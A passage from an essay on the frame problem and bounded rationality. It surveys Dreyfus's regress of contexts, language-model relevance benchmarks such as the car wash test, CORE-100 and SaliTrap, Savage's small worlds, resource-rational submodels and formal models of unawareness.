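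Fodor's answer is good if the aim is to explain how people manage, but it matters less to an engineer, who can try several boundaries and keep the one that works best. This is close to Loui's view, which doesn't require the reasoner to settle in advance what is relevant. Most irrelevant matters never come up, some relevant ones don't come up before time runs out, and designers can compare search strategies beforehand. At some level, Loui writes, "one has to take one's chances." A designer who accepts this also accepts that the robot will sometimes leave out something that matters.

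### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

A designer might try to write rules that specify what is relevant in each context. If a robot is making tea, the important result of taking a cup from the cupboard is that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the important result is that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Hubert Dreyfus objected that the robot must then recognize which context it is in. If it relies on features such as a boiling kettle, it first has to pick out the kettle from everything else in the kitchen. It also has to interpret the kettle, since the water may be for a hot-water bottle rather than tea. For that it needs a wider context, which it has to recognize from further features, and so on.

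A defender of the rules can reply that the regress stops somewhere. In chess it stops immediately, because the rules of the game determine what can matter. Dreyfus's followers answer that classical AI succeeded only in narrow domains like chess, whereas people cope with contexts that keep changing. Some of them preferred robots that react directly to their surroundings without storing a description of them. Dreyfus was only partly persuaded, and wrote that early robots of this type "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

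The regress is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to write the rules down, but less of one for a system that doesn't get its sense of context from written rules. Dreyfus thought that people work this way, responding to situations from experience.

A large language model also has no designer's list of contexts. It learns to predict text, and writers mostly mention what matters for their purpose, so its training text contains many human judgments about relevance. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values from text along with knowledge, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. On this view, an intelligence without such values would face the full frame problem.

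This account of where the ability comes from is plausible, but it also suggests a possible weakness. As *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) notes, citing the philosopher Paul Grice, people rarely state what they expect their listener to know already. Text may therefore help a model least with the most obvious facts, such as that you should bring your car to the car wash.

### Choosing from a supplied description

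*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns the frame problem into a test. The model plays a city guide and gets ten facts about the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosas in bloom. It has to say which facts affect the route to the library and suggest a route. A follow-up adds that the path near the café is closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterward. The café and the train delays hardly mattered for the first request, but they are relevant to the  second.

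Oka gave the test five times each to twelve models, one of them in two versions, without worked examples. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, including selection of relevant information, adaptability and clarity. ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, ChatGPT 4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Phi-3, the best of the small open models, averaged 28.0, and six of the thirteen entries averaged 10 or less.

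Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacity to give meaningful and stable answers to the problem. The test shows that the larger models of 2025 could sort such a list and revise the sorting, which R2D1 failed to do. But it is a weak measurement because it uses a single scenario, has no human scores for comparison, and was graded only by one of the models under test. Some of the small models also gave the same answer word for word all five times. Most importantly, the prompt contains every fact that matters, so a model only has to notice the unsafe building on a list of ten rather than think of it unprompted.

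Deciding what is relevant is much harder when there are hundreds of documents to choose from. John Vervaeke and colleagues proposed in 2012 that people make such problems manageable by repeatedly adjusting what they attend to as they learn more, a theory known as *relevance realization*. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) turned the theory into a method for language models, R3Con, even though Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and others have argued that no computation can realize relevance.

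R3Con first has a model summarize what each document contributes to the question. The model then summarizes each document again, this time with the first summaries of all the other documents as input. R3Con leaves out the first summary of the document itself because it might mislead the model. Next, the model designs a table or other structure that suits the question and fills it in from the documents. A coding agent then uses the result to work out the answer.

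The worked example asks whom Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. A reader can learn little from this alone, but in the ship's log the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. Once the model has both passages, it can count the captain among the victims. The other nine methods in the comparison all missed deaths aboard the ship.

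R3Con answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly on CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, compared with 50.8 percent for the best alternative using the same underlying model. On another benchmark, Loong, it scored 37.4 percent against 29.0. Without the relevance step, R3Con's scores fell to 52.6 percent on CorpusQA and 24.0 percent on Loong. Claude Code with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 70 percent on CorpusQA but cost $1,625 to run, compared with $439 for R3Con.

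These results support Fodor's claim that the importance of one item depends on the others, and show that a program can take account of this. But R3Con reads every document twice to find out what is relevant, and then reads them again to fill in the structure, so it does not confine its reasoning to what is relevant. Checking everything can work when there is little to check, and R1D1 would also have survived if it had had few enough implications to consider.

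### Preconditions nobody states

In February 2026, a question about a dirty car spread on social media. The nearest car wash is 50 meters away, and the owner asks whether to walk or drive there. Many chatbots recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls this a clean modern example of the frame problem, because the owner never mentions where the car is.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times and made it choose between the two answers. Only five models chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 chose driving seven times, and 33 models never chose it. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose driving.

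A model can also output "drive" for a bad reason. In a preliminary run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food pollutes, and driving is therefore cleaner. In the next ten runs, its answers included the same argument but recommended walking each time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested models on pairs of questions. Someone who wants a car washed should drive to the car wash, because the car has to be there, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. A model that answers "drive" in both cases has not responded to this precondition. Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, and the two questions in each pair differ by only a few words. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp makes the object light enough to carry. Human raters checked that each change reversed the better choice.

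*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests based on plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not proceed as if the plan were possible.

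The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the three tests. The car wash scores date from February 2026 and the others from July. A dash means the test did not include the model.

| Model | Car wash question | CORE-100, precondition applies | CORE-100, precondition removed | SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 44.5 |
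| GPT-5.4 | – | 92 | 69 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 96 | 88 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 99 | 88 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 99 | 83 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 99 | 81 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 94 | 77 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 87 | 76 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 90 | 75 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 80 | 61 | – |
| People | 71.5 | 96 | 90 | – |

On CORE-100, most models noticed the precondition when it applied. All ten did worse when it didn't apply, because they still chose the cautious option. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two cases about as well as the human raters did, although the raters' score is inflated because their agreement was also used to select the pairs. The same model avoided only 14.4 percent of the traps in SaliTrap. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already made a strong model fail, so their scores don't indicate how often models fail in everyday use.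 Scores improved between releases, from 44.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 54.8 percent for Opus 4.7, which came out two months later. Newer models may do better.

Questions in which an object has to be at the destination remained the hardest. Models got 73 percent of these right on average when the precondition applied, compared with at least 92 percent of other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time.

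Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven open models and measured how strongly each preferred walking. The preference fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted it toward driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models therefore recommended walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. They seem to have weighed the need for the car as one consideration among several, because if they had treated it as a requirement, they would have recommended driving at every distance.

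This suggests that the models have learned the precondition but do not use it properly. Wu and colleagues found support for this when they revisited cases where four models had identified a trap and complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of two open models to detect whether the precondition applied. It was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. They then took activity from a prompt that stated the precondition and inserted it while the model processed a prompt that didn't. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B and had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier's accuracy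 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompts came from an older benchmark in which the paired versions often differed by ten words or so, and it may have detected some of those other differences.

Prompts that make a model reason more carefully have had mixed results. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that a prompt raised one model's score on the car wash question from 0 to 85 percent by making it work through the problem in a fixed structure. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 percent over 100 trials when given the same structure alone. When the structure was placed inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model scored 0 percent with one and 30 percent with another.

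Wu and colleagues also raised scores on SaliTrap with a short instruction to first check whether the task is feasible. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model suspicious of everything would also raise scores. On the pairs in CORE-100, where such suspicion would not work, only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, of about four percentage points.

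### Features nobody described

The car wash question doesn't mention where the car has to be, but anyone who knows how car washes work can supply that fact. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) encodes it in a few lines of logic. Its axioms imply that only a car wash can wash the car, and only when the two are in the same place. Working backward from the goal, a program can derive that the car has to move and that its owner should drive, whatever the distance. But somebody had to write the axiom about location, and the program would still send the owner to a car wash that was closed for repairs.

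*HEARSAYBENCH* sets a harder task by leaving out the circumstance that limits the person asking for help. Its 400 messages are based on situations in United Nations and human rights reports. For example, a refugee without papers may ask how to treat a burn without explaining why the obvious options are unavailable. The model has to infer the missing circumstance from indirect evidence, such as an elaborate workaround for a simple problem.

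The instruction to fetch the cup gives no such evidence that there is a spoon in it. A robot with general knowledge about cups can know that they sometimes contain spoons, which is a good reason to look, but it has to look to find out whether this cup contains one. Similarly, Layzell could have learned from a language model trained on a lot of text about electronics that circuit-board tracks can pick up radio signals. But the model could also have listed heat, vibration, fluorescent lights and many other things, and Layzell would have had to decide which of them to check.

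Tests with an answer key cannot measure how well a model would do at noticing relevant features that nobody has listed, because test writers have to know about a feature before they can write a question about it. A test writer had to realize that a couch is too heavy to carry before replacing it with a lamp. No one could have written a question about the radio waves when the circuit experiment began, because no one had thought of them yet.

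## Bounded rationality and small worlds

Checking for every possible kind of interference would have taken Layzell time that the experiment needed. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have studied how a reasoner should act when looking and thinking both take time and effort. Some of their results support deliberately leaving out relevant features.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training, won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how organizations make decisions. Economists usually modeled people as quickly calculating which of all their options is best. Simon objected, according to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, that information about the options is costly and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. He called rationality under these limits bounded rationality. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) made the limits of the person choosing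 part of the definition of a rational choice.

A person can satisfice, which means setting a standard and accepting an option that meets it, instead of looking for the best one. A robot putting a cup on a crowded table can take the first gap that is wide enough, without measuring the others. It doesn't have to list every gap, but it still has to decide what makes a gap good enough. If the standard covers only width, the robot may put the cup next to a toddler's elbow.

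### When it pays not to look

Suppose the robot needs 2 seconds to look into a cup for a spoon. One cup in 100 holds a spoon, and a spoon the robot doesn't notice will drop and delay it by 60 seconds. If the robot never looks, it loses an average of 60/100 = 0.6 seconds per cup, which is less than the 2 seconds looking would take. The robot therefore does better if it leaves spoons out of its model of the cup.

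In general, looking pays when

p × L > c

where p is the probability of a spoon, L is the loss if the robot drops it, and c is the cost of looking. With a loss of 60 seconds, the robot should start looking once more than 1 cup in 30 holds a spoon. With 1 cup in 100, it should start once the loss exceeds 200 seconds. If a falling spoon would crack a glass stove top that takes three hours to replace, the expected loss is 108 seconds per cup, and the robot should obviously look. A better camera can also change the answer. If looking takes half a second, it pays even in the original kitchen.

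The spoon is relevant in all these cases because it makes the outcome worse. A designer who knows a feature is relevant still has to decide whether it is worth including.

Simon later distinguished substantive rationality, which depends on whether an action suits the goal and the circumstances, from procedural rationality, which depends on how the person reached the decision. When the robot drops a spoon from the hundredth cup, it fails substantively but not procedurally. Someone who sees only the dropped spoon can't tell which kind of failure it was.

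The calculation also takes time. If the robot considered 1,000 things that might be in the cup, at a hundredth of a second each, it would spend 10 seconds deciding whether to take a 2-second look. This would repeat the mistake of R2D1, the robot that was still identifying things to ignore when the bomb went off. It is better for the designer to do the calculation once, in advance, and give the robot the resulting rule.

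### Savage's omelet and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage developed Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory behind such calculations, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every consequence, and then picked the act with the highest expected value.

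Savage (1972) illustrates it with someone making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth, still in its shell, may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

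Breaking the egg into a saucer is a check, like looking into the cup, and it leaves a saucer to wash. The table describes a small world, a decision problem for which someone has listed all the possible states, acts and outcomes in advance. In a large world, the decision-maker has no such list.

A cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage deals with this by splitting each of his two states, in which the sixth egg is good or rotten, according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The same method works for any doubt the cook has, but it can't add a state for something the cook has never thought of.

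Savage defines a state as a description that leaves out nothing relevant. A smaller world comes from a larger one by merging states, not by deleting them. If the larger world is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of its states, one for each combination of the other eleven. In the same way, "the cup is on the shelf" covers both a cup with a spoon in it and one without. The largest world, which Savage calls the grand world, contains every distinction that could matter to any decision in a person's life.

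Merging states makes the consequences uncertain. In another of Savage's examples, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible, each costing a thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and Jones would regret buying either car if someone in the family fell ill. Each car looks like a definite prize and counts as a consequence in the small world, but in the grand world it is an act with uncertain results of its own.

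This can distort the probabilities too. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and Jones can choose a ticket that wins an umbrella if it rains or one that wins an umbrella if it stays dry. The umbrella is worth 3 to Jones in the rain and 1 in dry weather, but the small world includes it only as "umbrella". Jones will value the first ticket three times as highly as the second. Anyone who infers Jones's beliefs from these values, as the theory prescribes, will conclude that Jones puts the chance of rain at 75 percent. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all the axioms and still have this fault. He doubted that anyone would be fooled by such a world, but admitted he had no practical test for the fault.

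Using the grand world directly would avoid the problem, but Savage did not think anyone could. A person would have to consider every unknown state of the world and then choose one policy for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They have to divide life into small worlds, but Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing them. He suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience and that no sharp general principles exist for it.

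### Binmore's restriction

The economist Ken Binmore thinks later economists forgot this. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he compares them to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, but those of a triangle the size of a continent do not. He would similarly restrict Bayesian decision theory to small worlds, such as games, whose rules fix what can happen.

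The reason lies in where the probabilities come from. On Binmore's reading of Savage, a person starts with gut feelings. They imagine each possible course of events, ask what they would believe after it, and adjust the answers until they are all consistent. This gives them their starting probabilities. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new information, merely saves them from having to remember all the answers. In a large world nobody can go through every course of events. Something may happen that the person never considered, and they may have to change the list of states itself, which Bayes' rule cannot do.

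Binmore quotes Savage as calling it ridiculous to apply his own decision theory outside a small world. That stretches the passage a little, since Savage was ridiculing the idea of planning a whole life at once. But Savage also wrote that the theory's claim to realism depends on small decisions working like that grand decision in miniature. If so, anyone who applies the theory to a particular small world needs a reason to think that decisions in it work that way, and Binmore is right to ask for one.

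### Choosing a smaller model

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgment, but cognitive scientists have tried to calculate it. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, represent what a person knows about causes as a network. Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from causes to effects, and each arrow has a strength. The full model contains every variable that might matter, and a submodel drops some of them. The best submodel is

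P̃ = argmin [ KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*) ]

where the minimum is over all available submodels. P is the full model's answer to a question, expressed as probabilities, and P\* is the submodel's answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second is from the first in bits of information, and is zero if they agree. The last term, c, is the cost of computing with the submodel, such as a fixed charge for each variable.

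In one of their cases, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and a reasoner must judge whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. Suppose each possibility has a prior probability of 50 percent. Either would certainly make her wear the cycling gloves, but only going cycling would certainly make her take the bicycle. Suppose also that she has a 5 percent chance of wearing the gloves for some unlisted reason, and separately a 5 percent chance of having the bicycle for one. The full model then gives a 67.3 percent probability that she has the bicycle. A submodel that omits the lost gloves gives 95.5 percent, and diverges from the full model by 0.594 bits. If the penalty for each variable is 0.02 bits, the reasoner should keep the lost gloves in the model.

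Whether it is safe to ignore the lost gloves depends on what the answer is for. Leaving them out does no harm to a yes-or-no guess, because both models make "yes" the likelier answer. Icard and Goodman assume a reasoner who guesses at random in proportion to the probabilities, and this reasoner does better with the submodel, guessing correctly about 66 percent of the time instead of 56. The advantage comes entirely from this crude way of guessing, since a reasoner who always chose the likelier answer would be right 67 percent of the time with either model. But the submodel would lead someone to wrongly accept a bet that is worth taking only if the probability of "yes" is above 80 percent.

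The full model can be infinite. For example, tomorrow's air pressure depends on today's, today's on yesterday's, and so on, while the reasoner sees only whether each day was sunny or cloudy. Icard and Goodman found that with a penalty of 0.02 bits for each earlier day included, the best submodel goes back between one and three days, depending on how persistent the weather is.

They concede that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view. To find out how much accuracy a submodel loses, someone has to compare it with the full model, which is the computation the submodel was supposed to avoid. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, add that a reasoner who tried to identify everything relevant before starting to reason might never start. Their alternative works backward from the question, one cause at a time, and at each step calculates the highest and lowest values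 the answer could still have. In the weather example, if every day so far has been sunny, three steps are enough to show that high pressure tomorrow is more likely than not. The reasoner can then stop without looking at the rest of the network, although every cause it reaches was already in the network.

### When memory is the limit

A world can also be too large for a reasoner who has a complete list of its states. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) measures a world's size as N/M, where N is the number of possible states of the world and M is the number of possible states of the reasoner's memory. In the model, the reasoner repeatedly guesses the state of the world, receives a noisy signal about it, and may move to a different memory state.

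Suppose the world has three equally likely states, each with a signal that points to it, and a reasoner has three memory states. The correct signal is twice as likely as each of the other two, so it arrives half the time. A reasoner who follows the latest signal is therefore right 50 percent of the time. Another reasoner ignores the third state of the world and uses all three memory states to tell the first two apart, with the extra one recording how confident the guess is. This reasoner can get arbitrarily close to being right 80 percent of the time in those two states but is always wrong in the third. The average is about 53 percent, so ignoring a state is better here. If the correct signal is four times as likely as each of the others, following the latest signal is better, at 67 percent against 63 percent. The two methods do equally well when the correct signal is three times as likely.

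Leung proves that with enough memory for a given problem, the best reasoner ignores no state. When memory is scarce, it is best to ignore states that are unlikely, matter little, or are hard to tell apart from others. If the number of states grows at least as fast as memory, any reasoner eventually ignores almost all of them. These results don't require assuming that the world is always larger than the agent.

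The name comes from Savage, but size means something different in Leung's model, where more memory turns a big world into a small one. More memory would not have helped Layzell, who could easily have remembered one more source of interference. The designer of the reasoner in Leung's model knows all N states and how likely each signal is in each of them, so even the "big" world is small in Savage's sense.

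### Simplified models in people

People seem to plan with simplified models. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) had 161 people move a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze had seven obstacles, all visible. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The researchers compared the ratings with a formula much like the one for the cup. The value of a simplified maze is the value of the plan it leads to, tested in the real maze, minus one point for each obstacle it includes. Each step also takes away one point, so, roughly, an obstacle is worth including if it saves more than one step. A computer worked out a plan for each of the 128 combinations of obstacles in each maze to find which obstacles were worth including. People were generally more aware of the obstacles worth including than of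 the others.

To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. They also had other people look at the mazes without planning, or follow a marked path through them. The formula still helped to predict what the planners remembered after accounting for what these other groups remembered. It was also one of the two most informative predictors on all nine measures, when compared with ten alternatives such as distance from the route. This is good evidence that people leave things out sensibly when everything is in view, but it isn't evidence about obstacles they can't see. The researchers say that how people find a good simplification is a separate question.

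A later paper, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), also penalizes a representation for each object it includes, but allows for a bias toward ignoring particular things, such as ice. Someone who tends to ignore ice might choose a route that would be good if the road had none.

Unlike the mazes, which came with a list of obstacles, everyday questions don't come with a list of what might be relevant. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build a small model for each question from whatever they know that seems relevant. In the program they wrote to do this, a language model translates the question into code, suggests background facts (such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster), and works out which variables depend on which. It then writes a short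 program containing those variables, and a standard algorithm calculates the probabilities. At each stage the language model generates several candidates, and the one with the best score goes on to the next stage.

Wong and colleagues compared this program with people in three experiments about sports. In the first, both received detailed descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon contests, then judged the athletes' abilities and who would win the next match. The descriptions in the second named the relevant variables but left out how they were connected. For the third, the researchers asked other people for new information that would change their predictions, and added it to the descriptions. In all three, the program's answers were closer to people's than those of the same language model alone, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

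This is a practical way to choose a small world, a task Savage could not reduce to rules. It hands the choice to a language model. The experiments measured the program's agreement with people, not its accuracy, so overlooking a feature that people also overlooked would not have lowered its score. The third experiment tested only whether the program could use a new consideration once someone had mentioned it.

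### What the calculation cannot justify

These calculations can justify leaving out a feature only if someone has already thought of it. The case for leaving out the spoon used a probability of 1 in 100 and a loss of 60 seconds, and somebody had to think of spoons to supply either number. Icard and Goodman need the lost gloves in the full model before they can work out how much is lost by dropping them, and the computer that solved the mazes had all seven obstacles.

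Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, which differs from giving it a low probability. If a designer assigns every unlisted feature a probability of zero, the expected loss from omitting that feature is also zero, however bad the outcome would be. The calculation will then favor omitting disastrous features as well as harmless ones. Bird and Layzell had no figure for radio waves to put into such a calculation, so they can't have decided that checking for them was not worth the effort.

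Two designers could build identical robots that never look into cups, one after doing the calculation and the other without ever thinking of spoons. Their robots will drop the same number of spoons. But if a café buys both robots to clear tables, and most of its cups come with a spoon, the first designer has a reason to redo the calculation.

A defender of bounded rationality can reply that successful reasoners rarely calculate like this. They use rules of thumb that learning or evolution has selected because they worked, and such a rule can protect against things that nobody listed. A robot that practices carrying cups may learn to keep them level because it then has fewer accidents, and so keep the spoon in the cup without representing spoons. Binmore similarly allows statisticians to choose starting probabilities that have worked well in similar problems, and describes this as using history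 as an imperfect substitute for thinking through every possible future.

The reply is sound, and it probably explains much of how people and animals cope. But it depends on the new problem being similar to the old ones, and a rule of thumb usually doesn't specify which similarities it relies on. The robot that learned not to look into cups in a kitchen where 1 in 100 held a spoon would lose almost a minute per cup in a café where nearly every cup did. It could learn from its mistakes there, because a dropped spoon does little harm, but it would have less chance to learn if its first mistake cracked the stove top.

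Selection gave Layzell's circuits solutions of this kind, such as the oscillators that worked for as long as the soldering iron stayed plugged in.

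## Possibilities nobody has thought of

An uncertain designer may put the chance of a spoon in the cup at 1 in 100 and leave the spoon out of the cup robot's model. A designer who is certain that nobody in the household leaves spoons in cups puts the chance at zero. An unaware designer leaves the spoon out because spoons never came to mind, and so has given it no probability, not even zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, treats this distinction between zero probability and no probability as part of the definition of unawareness.

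Bets would distinguish the three designers. For a ticket that pays $100 if the cup has no spoon in it, the certain designer would pay almost $100 and the uncertain one up to $99. For a ticket that pays $100 if there is a spoon, the certain designer would pay nothing and the uncertain one up to $1. If the same bets were clauses in the fine print of a purchase contract, the unaware designer would skim past them, and neither clause would affect what this designer would pay for the purchase. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) defines unawareness by this behavior: a person is unaware of an event if they choose as though neither the event nor its opposite could make any difference. The test is awkward to run because asking people about an event makes them aware of it.

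People can be unaware of a possibility because they fail to attend to it or because they lack the concepts to think of it, a distinction Fritz and Lederman (2016) draw in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. Layzell knew what radio was but did not attend to it, while the Icelanders who built their country's first hydropower plant in 1904 could hardly have considered its benefit to the climate. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, group the two together because in both cases the person could not have used the possibility in the decision without more evidence or reflection. The remedies still differ, since a checklist might have helped Layzell, but nobody in 1904 was likely to write one that included effects on the climate.

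### A theorem about unawareness

Economists tried to represent unawareness with the same tool they used for knowledge, a single list of states. Call the whole list Ω. An event E, such as "there is a spoon in the cup", is the set of states in which it is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proposed three conditions on unawareness:

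- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). Someone unaware of the spoon doesn't know it is there, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of the spoon in particular, though they may know that they are unaware of something.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone unaware of the spoon is also unaware of being unaware of it.

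To these they added a condition on knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. The four conditions together imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the designer is unaware of the spoon. By AU introspection, the designer is also unaware of this unawareness. By plausibility, the designer then doesn't know that they don't know about the unawareness. But by KU introspection, "the designer doesn't know about the unawareness" is true in every state, so by necessitation the designer does know that they don't know about it, which is a contradiction.

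Weakening necessitation does not help much. One substitute is monotonicity, the condition that anyone who knows E also knows whatever E implies. Under monotonicity, a person who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) keeps the single list and requires necessitation only in states where the agent is aware of everything. But a designer who has never thought of spoons should still know that the cup is either on the shelf or not. Dekel and colleagues had already shown that if people know at least this much about anything they are aware of, a person unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything.

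Their version of a Sherlock Holmes story shows where earlier attempts went wrong. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. When Watson hears a bark or a howl, he knows who the intruder is. When he hears nothing, he fails to conclude that nobody came, and still considers all three cases possible. On the quiet night he doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of that possibility. But he is unaware of it only on the quiet night, and by the same calculation he is aware of the quiet night. The model therefore makes Watson aware of his own unawareness.

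The theorem rules out a way of modeling people who haven't written a complete list of features, but it leaves open whether anybody could write one. In a standard model, every statement is either true or false in every state, and whether the agent knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. Such an agent has to understand the entire list of states, including those that differ only in whether there is a spoon in the cup.

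### Models with room for the unaware

Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem requires its conditions to hold in every state, although the arguments for those conditions cover only some states. To model rational players who doubt each other's rationality, a theorist has to include states in which the players are irrational. The theorist uses these states to represent the players' beliefs, not to predict their behavior. Similarly, states included only to represent an unaware person's beliefs may violate the conditions on unawareness.

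Some states must violate the conditions. To represent that a person doesn't know something, a model usually includes a state that the person can't rule out and in which it is false. The designer doesn't know that they don't know about their own unawareness, so the model needs a state in which they do know about it, and that state breaks KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which the agent is unaware of something and all the conditions hold in the state that represents the real situation. This seems to refute the claim in the title of the paper containing the theorem, although the proof is still valid.

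They also found a different obstacle. Two assumptions about awareness together imply that a person aware of one event is aware of every event. The first is that anyone aware of a statement is aware of its negation, and the second is that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so a person aware of E is aware of Ω, and hence of its negation, the empty set. The empty set is the same as "the empty set and F" for any event F, so the person is aware of F too. Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by rejecting the second assumption for some kinds of awareness. Rejecting it is reasonable when statements are treated as sets of states, because a set of states doesn't record how a statement is worded. "The cup is on the shelf" is true in the same states as "the cup is on the shelf, and it is on the shelf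 or has a spoon in it", but a designer can think of the first without thinking of the second.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single list of states with several lists that use different vocabularies. For the kitchen, a poor list might have two states, with the cup on the shelf or on the table. A richer list has four, because it also records whether there is a spoon in the cup. Removing the information about the spoon turns each rich state into the corresponding poor one. The actual state is a rich one, in which the cup is on the shelf with a spoon in it, but the unaware designer considers only poor states possible. In those states "there is a spoon" is neither true nor false. The contradiction disappears because the designer still knows every logical truth about cups and shelves but need not know logical truths about spoons.

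That model defines unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this misdescribes overconfident people. Suppose an investor wrongly believes that they know a firm is profitable. Because the firm isn't profitable, they don't know that it is, and they don't know that they don't know. The definition therefore implies that they are unaware of the idea that the firm is profitable, when they may really be unaware of a sophisticated kind of fraud. Holliday represents awareness separately from knowledge, using incomplete descriptions of the world that can be made more specific, and avoids the theorem by weakening plausibility.

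A theorist can use these models to describe what somebody else has overlooked. But the theorist has to know about the spoon to model the kitchen with two lists, so a designer who had overlooked the spoon could not have used the model to discover it.

### Changing beliefs after a discovery

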